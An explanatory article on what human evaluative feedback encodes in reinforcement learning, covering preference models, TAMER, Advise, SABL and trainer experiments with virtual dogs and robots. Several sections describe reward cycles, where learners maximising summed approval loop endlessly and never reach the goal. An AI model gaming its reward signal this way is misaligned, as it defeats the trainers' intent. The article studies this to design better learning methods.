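# What human evaluative feedback encodes: return, regret or advantage over current behaviour

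## What a judgement of behaviour could be measuring

With human evaluative feedback, a person teaches a machine by judging what it does. The person watches a robot or a game-playing program and says "good" or "bad", or looks at two stretches of its behaviour and picks the better one. The person does not have to write the goal as a formula or be able to perform the task. A learning algorithm uses the judgements to adjust the machine's behaviour so that people will judge it more favourably.

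The algorithm needs a number, and "good" could stand for several. Someone who says "good" to a robot that has just turned left may mean that the turn was pleasant in itself, that it will end well, that no other turn would have been better, or only that it beats what the robot usually does at that corner. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) count interpreting this signal correctly among the main challenges of learning from evaluative feedback. They observe that researchers have typically equated the feedback with some quantity from reinforcement learning, and that each choice of quantity has led to a different kind of method.

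### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner finds out, largely by trial and error, how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The learner (the literature mostly calls it the agent) starts each step in a *state*, s, such as its position on a map, and takes an *action*, a. The action brings a *reward*, r, which is a single number for that step, and moves the learner to a next state. The learner chooses its actions according to a *policy*, π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

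In a simple example, a small map has a start square, a goal and three routes between them. The direct route takes two steps, each with a reward of −1. The detour takes four steps, also at −1 each. The muddy route takes two steps, an ordinary one at −1 and one through mud at −9. A learner cannot leave a route once it has set out, and nothing on the map is random.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the task:

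G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0 only the next step counts, so the three routes on the map would have the same return, since each begins with a step at −1. At γ = 1 later rewards don't shrink, and the returns are −2 for the direct route, −4 for the detour and −10 for the mud.

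A return is what one run brings in. A *value* is an average of returns over whatever is random, in the world or in the learner's own choices. The *state value* V^π(s) is the expected return from state s for a learner that follows policy π:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The *action value* Q^π(s,a) is the expected return for a learner that takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have chosen there, and follows π afterwards:

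Q^π(s,a) = E[r + γV^π(s′)], where s′ is the next state

The state value is then the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

The first step of the detour gives −1 and the three remaining steps give −1 each, so the action value of choosing the detour is −4. Action values generally depend on the policy followed afterwards, but on this map they do not, because there are no further choices after the learner picks a route. A learner that always takes the mud has a state value of −10 at the start square, and one that tosses a coin between the mud and the direct route has −6. The *optimal policy*, π*, has the highest values any policy can achieve, and its values are marked with a star. On this map it takes the direct route, so V*(start) = −2.

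### Better than what?

Nobody can tell from the figure −4 alone whether the first step of the detour deserves praise. That depends on the comparison. The *policy-relative advantage* compares the action with the learner's own current behaviour:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

It is positive when the action does better than the learner does on average from that state. The *optimal advantage* compares the action with the best behaviour possible:

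A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Feedback that encodes regret is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so a person who reported it faithfully could criticise an action but never praise one.

For the first step on each route, the numbers come out like this:

| First step of | Reward | Action value | Optimal advantage | Policy-relative advantage, learner now takes the mud | Same, learner now takes the detour | Same, learner now takes the direct route |
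|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −1 | −2 | 0 | +8 | +2 | 0 |
| Detour | −1 | −4 | −2 | +6 | 0 | −2 |
| Muddy route | −1 | −10 | −8 | 0 | −6 | −8 |

In the detour row, an honest judgement of the same step, with the same map and goal, could be −1, −4, −2, +6 or 0. Taking the detour is a large improvement for a learner that always goes through the mud, no change for one that already takes the detour, and a lapse for one that had mastered the direct route. If the learner takes the mud with probability p and the direct route otherwise, the detour's advantage is 8p − 2, which is negative when p is below one in four and positive when it is above. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) work out the general case in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Of three actions, the middling one has a positive advantage while the learner nearly always picks the worst, and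 a negative advantage once it nearly always picks the best.

The readings differ in when a person should object, as well as how strongly. All three first steps have the same reward, so a person who reported reward would not object to turning towards the mud. She would object one step later, when the reward is −9. A person who reported either kind of advantage would object to the turn itself. She would not object to the next step, because a learner at the edge of the mud has only one available action, so that action has an advantage of exactly zero.

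These quantities also require the person to know different things. To report reward, she only needs to look at the current step. To report an action value, she has to forecast what will follow. For the optimal advantage, she has to know what the best alternative was. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue for a reading of this kind in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, but concede that it will hold less well where people have less expertise. For the policy-relative advantage, she needs a sense of how the learner usually acts. She cannot look inside the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, so in practice she has to estimate its policy by watching what it does.

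### Single steps and pairs of clips

The judgements discussed so far have been *approval signals*, positive or negative feedback on single actions that a person gives with a word, a button or a slider while the learner is at work. The main alternative is to show people two recordings and ask which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used clips of one to two seconds. Raters could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer. Such a clip is called a *segment*, a short sequence of states and actions, usually written σ.

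*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) lists six forms of feedback, including demonstrations and corrections, and treats ratings and comparisons as separate forms. A rating gives a piece of behaviour a number, say from 1 to 10, while a comparison only puts pieces of behaviour in order. A comparison has no zero point, so the question of what counts as neutral doesn't arise. But a segment contains several steps, and it is unclear how the rater combines them into one overall impression.

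One candidate for that impression is the segment's *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. Another is its *regret*, the negated sum of its optimal advantages:

regret(σ) = −Σ A*(sₜ,aₜ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)]

Regret measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best ones. (The word also has an older, related use in reinforcement learning, which Murphy describes as the gap in expected reward between a learner's whole policy and some reference policy.) The first two steps of the detour and the two steps of the direct route both have a partial return of −2, but the detour clip has a regret of 2 and the direct route has a regret of 0, because the detour clip ends with half the journey left. The bootstrapped return, another candidate, adds the reward the rater expects after the clip ends to the partial return.

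People are not perfectly consistent, so a *preference model*, the assumed formula for how raters choose, gives a probability. Nearly all the models at issue here share one rule, the logistic or Boltzmann choice rule:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score₁ − score₂))

Economists and psychologists know a general form of it as the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the probability that one beats the other. Suppose a rater sees the whole direct route and the whole detour, and scores them by return at −2 and −4. The difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that she prefers the direct route. Scoring by negated regret gives 0 and −2, so the difference and the probability are the same. Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both segments start from the same state,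 run to the end of the task and involve no chance. If she sees only the first two steps of each route, however, partial return predicts a probability of 0.5, while regret still predicts 0.88.

Researchers adjust the rule for human error in two ways. Some multiply the difference in scores by a rationality coefficient, β, as Metz and colleagues do. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β grows she picks the higher score more reliably. Multiplying every reward by the same factor has the same effect, so many papers leave β out. Even with a small β, the rule predicts almost no mistakes when the difference is very large, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which turns the 0.88 above into 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

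An algorithm uses the rule in reverse. It can observe the rater's choices but not the rewards in her head, so it searches for a reward function under which those choices would have been likely. The usual measure of misfit is the *cross-entropy loss*, which for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives the direct route a probability of 0.88 and the rater picks it, the loss is about 0.13. If she picks the detour, the loss is about 2.13, and the search moves towards rewards that make the detour score higher. Someone must decide what the scores measure before the search can start. Fitting the same choices with partial return and with regret can lead to different reward functions, and the fitting procedure alone does not reveal whether the chosen score is wrong.

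### Describing people, advising them and misreading them

Arguments about which reading is right often run together questions that have different answers.

The descriptive question is which quantity best predicts the judgements people make. Only experiments can settle it, and there may be no single answer. Zhang and colleagues report that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others mostly punish. They also cite an experiment in which researchers changed what a trainer's silence meant by giving trainers different instructions beforehand.

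A normative question, which can be studied without human subjects, is which quantity would be most useful if people's judgements did follow it. Knox and colleagues imagine an endless supply of judgements that follow a given formula, and check whether those judgements contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The map roughly illustrates why the choice of quantity matters. A learner given the optimal advantages of the three first steps (0, −2, −8) can pick the best step from those alone. The rewards for the same steps are all −1, so a learner given rewards can't choose between them until someone has judged the rest of each route.

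The model that describes how people choose can differ from the one a designer wants them to follow, and the designer must then decide whether to change the model or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for methods that learn from such choices), argue that this can happen even when the description is perfect. A designer might still want raters to follow another model because it makes the algorithm simpler, needs fewer judgements or comes with a mathematical guarantee.

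*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the algorithm assumes a different quantity from the one people report. In the case it studies, people judge by regret, but the algorithm treats their choices as based on partial return. On the map, this mistake does no harm, at least if the learner recovers the optimal advantages exactly. Adding these advantages along each route as if they were rewards gives totals of 0, −2 and −8, so the direct route still comes out best.

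The opposite mistake is serious. Suppose the person reports plain reward, but the algorithm treats each report as an optimal advantage, a judgement of the choice made at that square, and the learner takes whichever action has the best mark. At the start square all three actions have a mark of −1, so the learner has no reason to prefer any of them. It receives the −9 only at the edge of the mud, where it no longer has a choice. Although the person gave a strongly negative mark when she thought it was due, the learner is as likely as before to walk into the mud.

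## Approval treated as reward, and TAMER's alternative

A learner that only compares the marks for its next step can walk into the mud if those marks are plain rewards. The simplest way to avoid this is to treat every approval signal as a reward and choose the course of action with the largest expected total. Reinforcement learning algorithms already do this with rewards specified by a programmer, so the designer only has to let a person supply the rewards instead.

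Cobot, a software agent in the online chat community LambdaMOO, was an early system of this kind. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, enabled it to act unprompted and let the community's members reward or punish what it did. In five months, 254 members gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, cite work on Cobot as evidence that a person's feedback changes during learning, whereas a reward function normally stays the same. They suspect that people raise their standards as the learner improves, so the same action earns less approval later.

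In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) examined whether people give the kind of signal that a reinforcement learning algorithm expects. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. They dragged a mouse to send Sophie any number from −1 to 1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, treated each number as a reward. It keeps an estimate of every action's value and, after each step, moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The discount factor was 0.75, so a reward four steps away counted for about a third of an immediate one.

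Seventeen of the 18 teachers succeeded, so adding up approval can work. But the teachers often meant something that the algorithm could not represent. They could click on an object to attach a message to it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many people used them to point out what Sophie should pick up next. Fifteen of the 18 praised the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint, but Q-learning credited the praise to Sophie's last action. The teachers also gave more feedback per action as training went on, apparently because they saw that it was working, whereas Q-learning benefits most from early rewards.

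### Reward cycles and the bias towards praise

On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards that Sophie's teachers gave were positive. The robot's improvement alone does not explain this, because most of the teachers already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same bias in the records of two earlier experiments. People had trained programs to play Tetris in one and to solve Mountain Car in the other, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb out. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other one gave equal amounts. The 45 included all eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines a game, and many of those programs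 averaged less than one line.

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and some of their teachers said they expected it to learn better from praise. Or people may stop criticising the robot because it shows no immediate reaction.

The bias does serious damage when a learner tries to maximise total approval. Suppose a robot is two squares from its goal, and the trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. Walking straight there earns 2, and the task ends. Stepping forward and then back earns 0.5 and returns the robot to where it began, so it can repeat the loop. After five rounds it has earned 2.5, more than it would have earned by walking to the goal. Without discounting (γ = 1), a bonus at the goal does not help, however large it is, because the robot can always earn more by repeating the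 loop enough times. A loop with a positive total reward is a *reward cycle*, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit.

Discounting can break the cycle. From the middle square, finishing is worth 1. Stepping back and then going round for ever is worth

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

This comes to about 0.4 at γ = 0.7, so the robot finishes. At γ = 0.9 it is 2.1 and at γ = 0.99 it is 24.6, so the robot turns back. The behaviour changes at about γ = 0.82. A learner that looks further ahead is worse at this task, although it is better at maximising the trainer's approval.

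The trainer could also break the cycle by giving −1 or worse for each step back. In a larger task, though, she would have to make sure that no loop had a positive total, and Knox and Stone doubt that people can do this naturally. A designer could instead make every signal negative, so that the learner always gains by ending the task sooner. Knox and Stone reject this as well because it assumes that every ending is a success, when a robot that loses points with each step could also stop the losses by falling into a pit.

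### TAMER: predict the approval and look no further

In 2009 Knox and Stone proposed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that does not add up rewards over time. A programmed reward may arrive long after the decisions that earned it, so the learner has to work out which decisions those were. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already thought about where an action will lead and judges it within moments of seeing it. If so, the learner can treat the judgment as a label on the action, and the problem becomes one of *supervised learning*, in which an algorithm learns to predict labels from examples.

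TAMER first builds a model of the person. The model, Ĥ(s,a), predicts how much approval action a will receive in state s. In the versions that Knox and Stone tested, it is a weighted sum of features of the state and action:

Ĥ(s,a) = w · f(s,a)

Here f(s,a) is the list of features and w the list of weights, which start at zero.

When a signal h arrives, the algorithm must determine which action the feedback concerns. This is easy in Tetris, where the program places less than one piece per second, but in Mountain Car the car acts about every 0.15 seconds, faster than anyone can respond. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that feedback comes 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action it concerns, with every delay in that range equally likely. Each recent step gets a share of the credit, c, equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it. If the trainer presses the key just as a step ends,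 that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

The algorithm then blends the features of the recent steps according to their credit, compares the prediction for this blend with the actual signal, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error:

F = Σ cₜ f(sₜ,aₜ)

w ← w + α (h − w · F) F

The step size α controls how far each signal moves the weights. If the person gives no signal, the weights stay the same, since she may have looked away or left satisfied.

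Finally, the learner takes the action with the highest predicted approval in its current state. It ignores any approval that may follow later, which amounts to setting γ to 0. It also doesn't need to try actions at random, at least in the tasks Knox and Stone tested. If the trainer keeps criticising an action, its predicted approval eventually drops below that of some alternative, and the learner tries that instead.

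TAMER thus treats feedback the way other algorithms treat an action value, as a number that already includes the action's later consequences. Such numbers should not be added up. On the map with three routes, a trainer who reported action values would give −2 for the first step of the direct route and −1 for the second. The −2 already includes the −1 for the second step, so a learner that added the two values would count that step twice.

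But Knox and Stone point out that it is enough for TAMER's model to rank the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer does, so it doesn't need true action values. Action values and advantages give the same ranking, because subtracting the state value shifts every action's score by the same amount. A trainer who faithfully reported either would therefore produce the same behaviour. The model's ranking can be wrong if the trainer judges each action against the learner's current policy and that policy changes, because the model then combines scores given against different standards. Knox and Stone expected feedback to drift in some such way and recommended learning methods that can adapt to it.

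Nine people trained Tetris programs with two keys, one for praise and one for criticism. After two practice runs, their programs averaged 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Among comparable methods that learned from the game's score and updated their estimates during play, the best reached 50 lines after about 120 games. Methods that searched over whole policies eventually did far better. One cleared 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing useful after 500. In Mountain Car, 19 trainers produced better results over the first five attempts than a conventional algorithm tuned for performance over 20 attempts, though the algorithm then caught up. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

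These results are strong evidence that people can teach a machine quickly this way. They are weaker evidence about what feedback encodes, because the competing programs learned from the game's own rewards. Comparing the two readings required using the same kind of human feedback and varying how far ahead the learner looked.

(A later version, Deep TAMER, appeared in 2017. It put a deep neural network in place of the simpler model so that trainers could teach tasks with more complicated inputs, and kept the assumption that the person has already taken the long run into account.)

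### When looking ahead hurts, and when it helps

Designers of systems that learn from human reward had for years used low discount factors, which shorten a learner's horizon, without commenting on it. Discount factors below 0.9 are rare with programmed rewards. Knox and Stone surveyed such systems and found discount factors of 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie and another system, and 0.9 for two more. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to 13 per cent of its value. TAMER was the extreme case, with a discount factor of zero.

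Their first experiment used the feedback of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. They fitted a model of each person's feedback, froze it, and gave it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward function, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. The algorithm trained for 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps each. The car never reached the top with any of the 19 models at γ = 1, or with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the car collected more predicted approval per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the failing cars and saw each one moving in a loop.

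This experiment has a weakness, which Knox and Stone acknowledge. The trainers had worked with TAMER, which responds only to immediate approval, and might have given different feedback to a learner that planned ahead. So in a second experiment people trained the very learner under test. They recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest path took 19 steps. The robot fitted a model of the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, but used it as a reward function and planned with it. About 40 times per step, it went through all the squares and recalculated the value of each:

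V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′)]

Each trainer worked with one of five discount factors (γ), and the session ended once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After removing unusable sessions, the researchers had data from 42 trainers. Success fell steadily as γ rose. It was higher at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not statistically significant.

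The maze was small enough for Knox and Stone to check every trainer's feedback model for reward cycles, and they found at least one cycle in 35 of the 42 models. At γ = 0, all trainers gave more praise than criticism. At 0.99 and above, most gave more criticism than praise, and one trainer at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of those who gave mostly criticism had still created a reward cycle. The positive bias is therefore partly a response to how the learner behaves, and people can overcome it, though often not enough to avoid reward cycles.

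When Knox and Stone first published these results in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they suspected that γ = 0 would be best for most tasks that have an end. They conceded that if it was, "human reward" might be the wrong name for the signal, but their next experiment complicated this view.

It used the same maze, except that the robot returned to the start when it reached the water, and its calculations treated this as one more step in an endless task. Reaching the goal therefore no longer cut the robot off from future approval. In the two-square example, a robot that returns to the start earns 1 per step by finishing repeatedly, but only 0.25 per step by going forward and back. Praise for loops does no harm as long as the route through the goal earns more.

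With 107 trainers, Knox and Stone found no significant difference in success between the discount factors below 1. The highest rate of full success was at 0.99, which had done so badly when the task ended at the water. They describe this as the first successful training, using only live human reward, of a learner that gives substantial weight to distant rewards.

These learners also appear to have learned the goal itself, which TAMER could not have taught them. Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned the maze and started them from each of ten squares off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten. When the best path was blocked near its end, nine of the 19 found another route, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower settings. A robot that has learned only which action the trainer liked in each square has no basis for finding a detour, whereas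 one that has learned where the approval leads can plan one. The first test is weaker evidence, because robots trained at some settings may have visited those squares more often than robots trained at others. But the blocked-path test suggests that people's feedback can convey a goal as well as a set of correct moves, at least when the learner treats it as reward.

Those gains depended on a world small enough for the robot to recalculate every square many times a second. In larger tasks, a learner has to focus on states near its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed this restriction in the maze, with γ = 0.99 and still no end to the task, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, up from 93. They again attribute this to the bias towards praise. Squares the robot had visited had accumulated approval, while those it had never considered stayed at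 zero, so it kept returning to the squares it had visited and the trainer never got the chance to praise it near the water.

A further experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. The robot with full calculations and an endless task again did best. But when the task ended at the water or the pit, the robot with restricted calculations was significantly more likely than the one with full calculations to reach the water ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that the restricted robot did better because it was worse at finding the reward cycles, and so worse at pursuing the wrong objective. They advised keeping γ low in practical applications for now and treating learners that look further ahead as a research problem.

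### Approval as evidence about the right action

A third reading takes "good" to mean "that was the correct action", not an amount of anything. Since people make mistakes, the learner should treat this feedback as evidence. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) summarises the early history as a move in this direction, from using critique as reward to using it, more efficiently, as information about the policy.

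Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, set out a Bayesian method of this kind, called Advise, which treats feedback as direct labels on the policy. Suppose that each label is right with probability C, independently of the others, and that before any feedback an action is as likely to be correct as not. Let Δ be the number of times the person has approved of the action in a given state minus the number of times she has disapproved. Bayes' rule then gives

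P(action is correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one approval gives a probability of 0.8 and two give 0.94. One approval and one disapproval cancel out, returning the probability to 0.5. At C = 0.5 the person is guessing, and no amount of feedback changes the probability. If the learner also receives rewards from its environment, it can form a second set of probabilities from those, multiply each action's two probabilities, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

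Although Δ is a running total of approval, it does not bring back the score that the method was supposed to replace, because it belongs to one action in one state and the learner never adds it to the totals for later steps. A robot that walks in circles may accumulate stronger evidence that the trainer likes its forward steps, but going round again does not make its route any more valuable. The feedback therefore cannot create reward cycles in this way, although a badly designed environmental reward still could. Griffith and colleagues report that Advise outperformed leading methods of the time in some scenarios and coped well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback.

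The formula uses only explicit labels, so, like TAMER, it extracts no information from a trainer's silence. For some trainers, this discards a good deal of useful feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, show that people use feedback in many different ways. Silence from a trainer who mostly praises is mild criticism, while silence from one who mostly punishes means that the behaviour is fine.

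Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) accounts for the trainer's habits when estimating whether an action was correct. Suppose a trainer praises 80 per cent of correct actions and never reacts to wrong ones. Silence then has a probability of 0.2 after a correct action and 1 after a wrong one. If the learner began with even odds, silence lowers the probability that the action was correct to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. If the trainer instead criticises 80 per cent of wrong actions and never praises, silence raises that probability to about 0.83. A second version, I-SABL, also infers which kind of trainer it has.

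*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* introduced both algorithms and tested them with human trainers. Both learned faster than methods that treated feedback as a numeric reward. The task was a *contextual bandit*, in which the learner sees a situation and picks an action, but its choice has no effect on what comes next, so an action's reward is also its value. The faster learning must therefore have come from a better account of how people use praise, criticism and silence, not from a better guess about how far ahead the trainers were looking.

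## How approval changes with the learner's current behaviour

TAMER, Advise and SABL interpret approval differently, but all three assume that a trainer judges an action by a fixed standard, whatever the learner usually does. A trainer who judges by improvement may instead praise a clumsy step in the first lesson and criticise the same step in the fifth. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge this way.

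### The same step from three different dogs

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking through green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green. An "alright" dog avoided the green but took a longer route than necessary, going left, then up, then to the goal. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided the green. Before training began, the researchers showed participants examples of all three behaviours and told them which kind of dog they had, supposedly as a result of earlier training.

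After every step, participants moved a slider that started at "Do Nothing" in the middle. One end was labelled with praise and treats, and the other with scolding and a mild electric shock. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50. Each dog made three trips to the goal. On the first two it behaved as described. On the third, every dog took the "alright" route regardless of the feedback so far, so all participants judged the same first step from the same square, and only the dog's behaviour on the earlier trips differed.

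If people report policy-relative advantage, the sign of their marks for the "alright" step should depend on the learner's current behaviour, just as the sign of the detour's advantage on the map with three routes depended on the route the learner had been taking.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage predicts | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
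| Alright | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Good | Negative, the lowest of the three | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

The three groups differed significantly (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, people with bad dogs differed from each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple tests), but those two groups did not differ reliably from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues renamed the groups "improving", "steady" and "degrading" for the conference version of the paper and left the figures unchanged.

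These results are hard to explain if people were applying a fixed standard. If they had reported the step's reward, its optimal advantage or whether it was correct, the three groups should have given similar marks. An action value can depend on the learner's policy, but marks based on it would have differed in the opposite direction, because a dog that usually tramples the green has worse prospects after a step than one that avoids the green.

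The advantage reading correctly predicts the change of sign but gets the rest wrong. An alright dog's usual step has zero advantage, yet people's marks for it were clearly negative. The good dog's lapse should have drawn the harshest marks, but its marks were milder on average than the alright dog's. That difference could be due to chance.

Participants may have applied two standards at once. The step was a mistake compared with the best route, which would make everyone's marks negative, and participants with a bad dog may have added credit for improvement. Participants may also have reacted to whether the dog seemed to listen. Someone with an alright dog had probably criticised the step to the left twice already, then watched the dog take it again. That is a reason to scold harder, but it doesn't affect advantage, which depends only on how the dog behaves.

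The design limits what the experiment can establish. The researchers told participants how their dog usually behaved, so participants did not have to work it out themselves. The labels "bad" and "good" may have encouraged them to judge the dog against its reputation. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of participants, but treating the test statistics as rough t-tests suggests about 15 to 20 per group. The positive result for bad dogs is the weakest of the three, since a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. So there is better evidence that a dog's record changes people's marks than that people praise a flawed step when it is an improvement.

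### Less praise, or tired trainers?

If people judge by improvement, they should also praise the learner less as it gets better. Suppose a learner on the map takes the detour with probability p and the direct route otherwise. The direct route then has an advantage of 2p, which shrinks to zero as the learner stops taking the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues note that once the learner is perfect, all feedback of this kind is zero or negative. Behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to do something similar on purpose, gradually reducing praise for an action as the animal adopts it.

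MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier reports that trainers taper their feedback, but they accept that the trainers may have been getting tired. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students train TAMER programs to play Tetris. Their main hypothesis was that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well. They compared 27 such people with 30 who believed they were critiquing a recording, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups gave feedback. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one. Because these tests compare the two groups rather than early and late training, they do not establish that feedback declined.

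In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues made some programs play worse whenever their trainer's feedback became less frequent, while the others played as TAMER normally does. Across all participants, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose programs had learned to play well. The ten whose programs were made to play worse gave slightly more feedback than the 16 whose programs played normally, but the difference was marginal (p < 0.1). Fatigue alone would not explain this, but the difference could arise without a changing standard, because a trainer with a fixed standard also has more to criticise when the program makes more mistakes.

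Sophie's teachers gave more feedback as training went on. But how often people press a key is a poor test, because it combines the effects of the trainer's energy, the number of mistakes and the standard the trainer applies. A better test is how much praise the same correct step receives as the learner improves.

### Incentives and messages

Measurements of how approval changes with the learner's current behaviour come from a series of experiments designed for a different purpose. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) investigated what people expect a pupil to do with a reward. Someone who gives a dog a biscuit may treat it as an incentive and expect the dog to come back for more, or treat it as a message and expect the dog to conclude that it did the right thing. Loftin and colleagues had built SABL on a version of the idea that rewards are messages.

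A teacher who wants the pupil to learn a single act, such as pressing a lever, gives the same feedback whether she expects the pupil to treat it as an incentive or as a message. Her feedback can differ when the pupil can repeat a loop of actions. If she expects the pupil to treat feedback as an incentive, she has to avoid reward cycles, because the pupil will exploit them. She has no reason to worry about these cycles if she expects the pupil to treat feedback as a message, since praising a correct step twice only repeats the message.

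The researchers used a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles were garden. A dog had to walk from the bottom left corner to the house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 isolated steps, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move. Participants responded on a slider from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at 0.5.

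One six-step loop goes up the path, along the top, down through the garden and back to the start. A strict teacher would praise four of the steps and scold two. People's marks for this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, the 2019 article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues that extended this work, reports that 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, so they were not just failing to add up the marks.

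Ho and colleagues sorted the participants by their pattern of marks and found two large groups. One group, of 15 people, praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. The other, of 16, praised almost any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when asked to describe the task, so they had not misunderstood it. Their marks look more like plain reward for the tile where the dog ended up than a judgement of its choice. They also create an even easier reward cycle, since the dog can collect praise by walking back and forth along the path.

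A scale that mixes words with shocks and treats might have confused people about which kind of feedback they were giving. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new participants, half using a scale of physical consequences (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half using a verbal scale from harsh scolding to strong praise. The two groups produced reward cycles at similar rates (36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one).

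#### Praise for a dog that has learned

Next, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". The researchers had fixed its moves in advance so that it improved over the first five days, was perfect on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step loop on day 8. Praise for correct steps fell over time but was still about 0.65 on the last day, above the 0.5 that stood for "Good dog!". Feedback for the loop still added up to a positive total for 24 of the 37 participants, with an average of +0.67.

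Two perfect days may not be enough to convince a trainer that training is finished, so the researchers ran a longer version with 41 people in which the dog was perfect for seven days in a row. Praise fell by about 0.05 a day and was still 0.43 on day 12. At that rate, it would have reached zero after another nine days. The total for the six-step loop, +0.19, was no longer distinguishable from zero.

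This is better evidence of tapering than a count of key presses, because participants had to respond to every step and the researchers compared marks for correct steps only. Fatigue could still explain the tapering, since a tired person might push the slider less far. The dog got worse again on day 13. If people then praised correct steps more, fatigue would be an unlikely explanation, but the analysis of praise covers only days 2 to 12.

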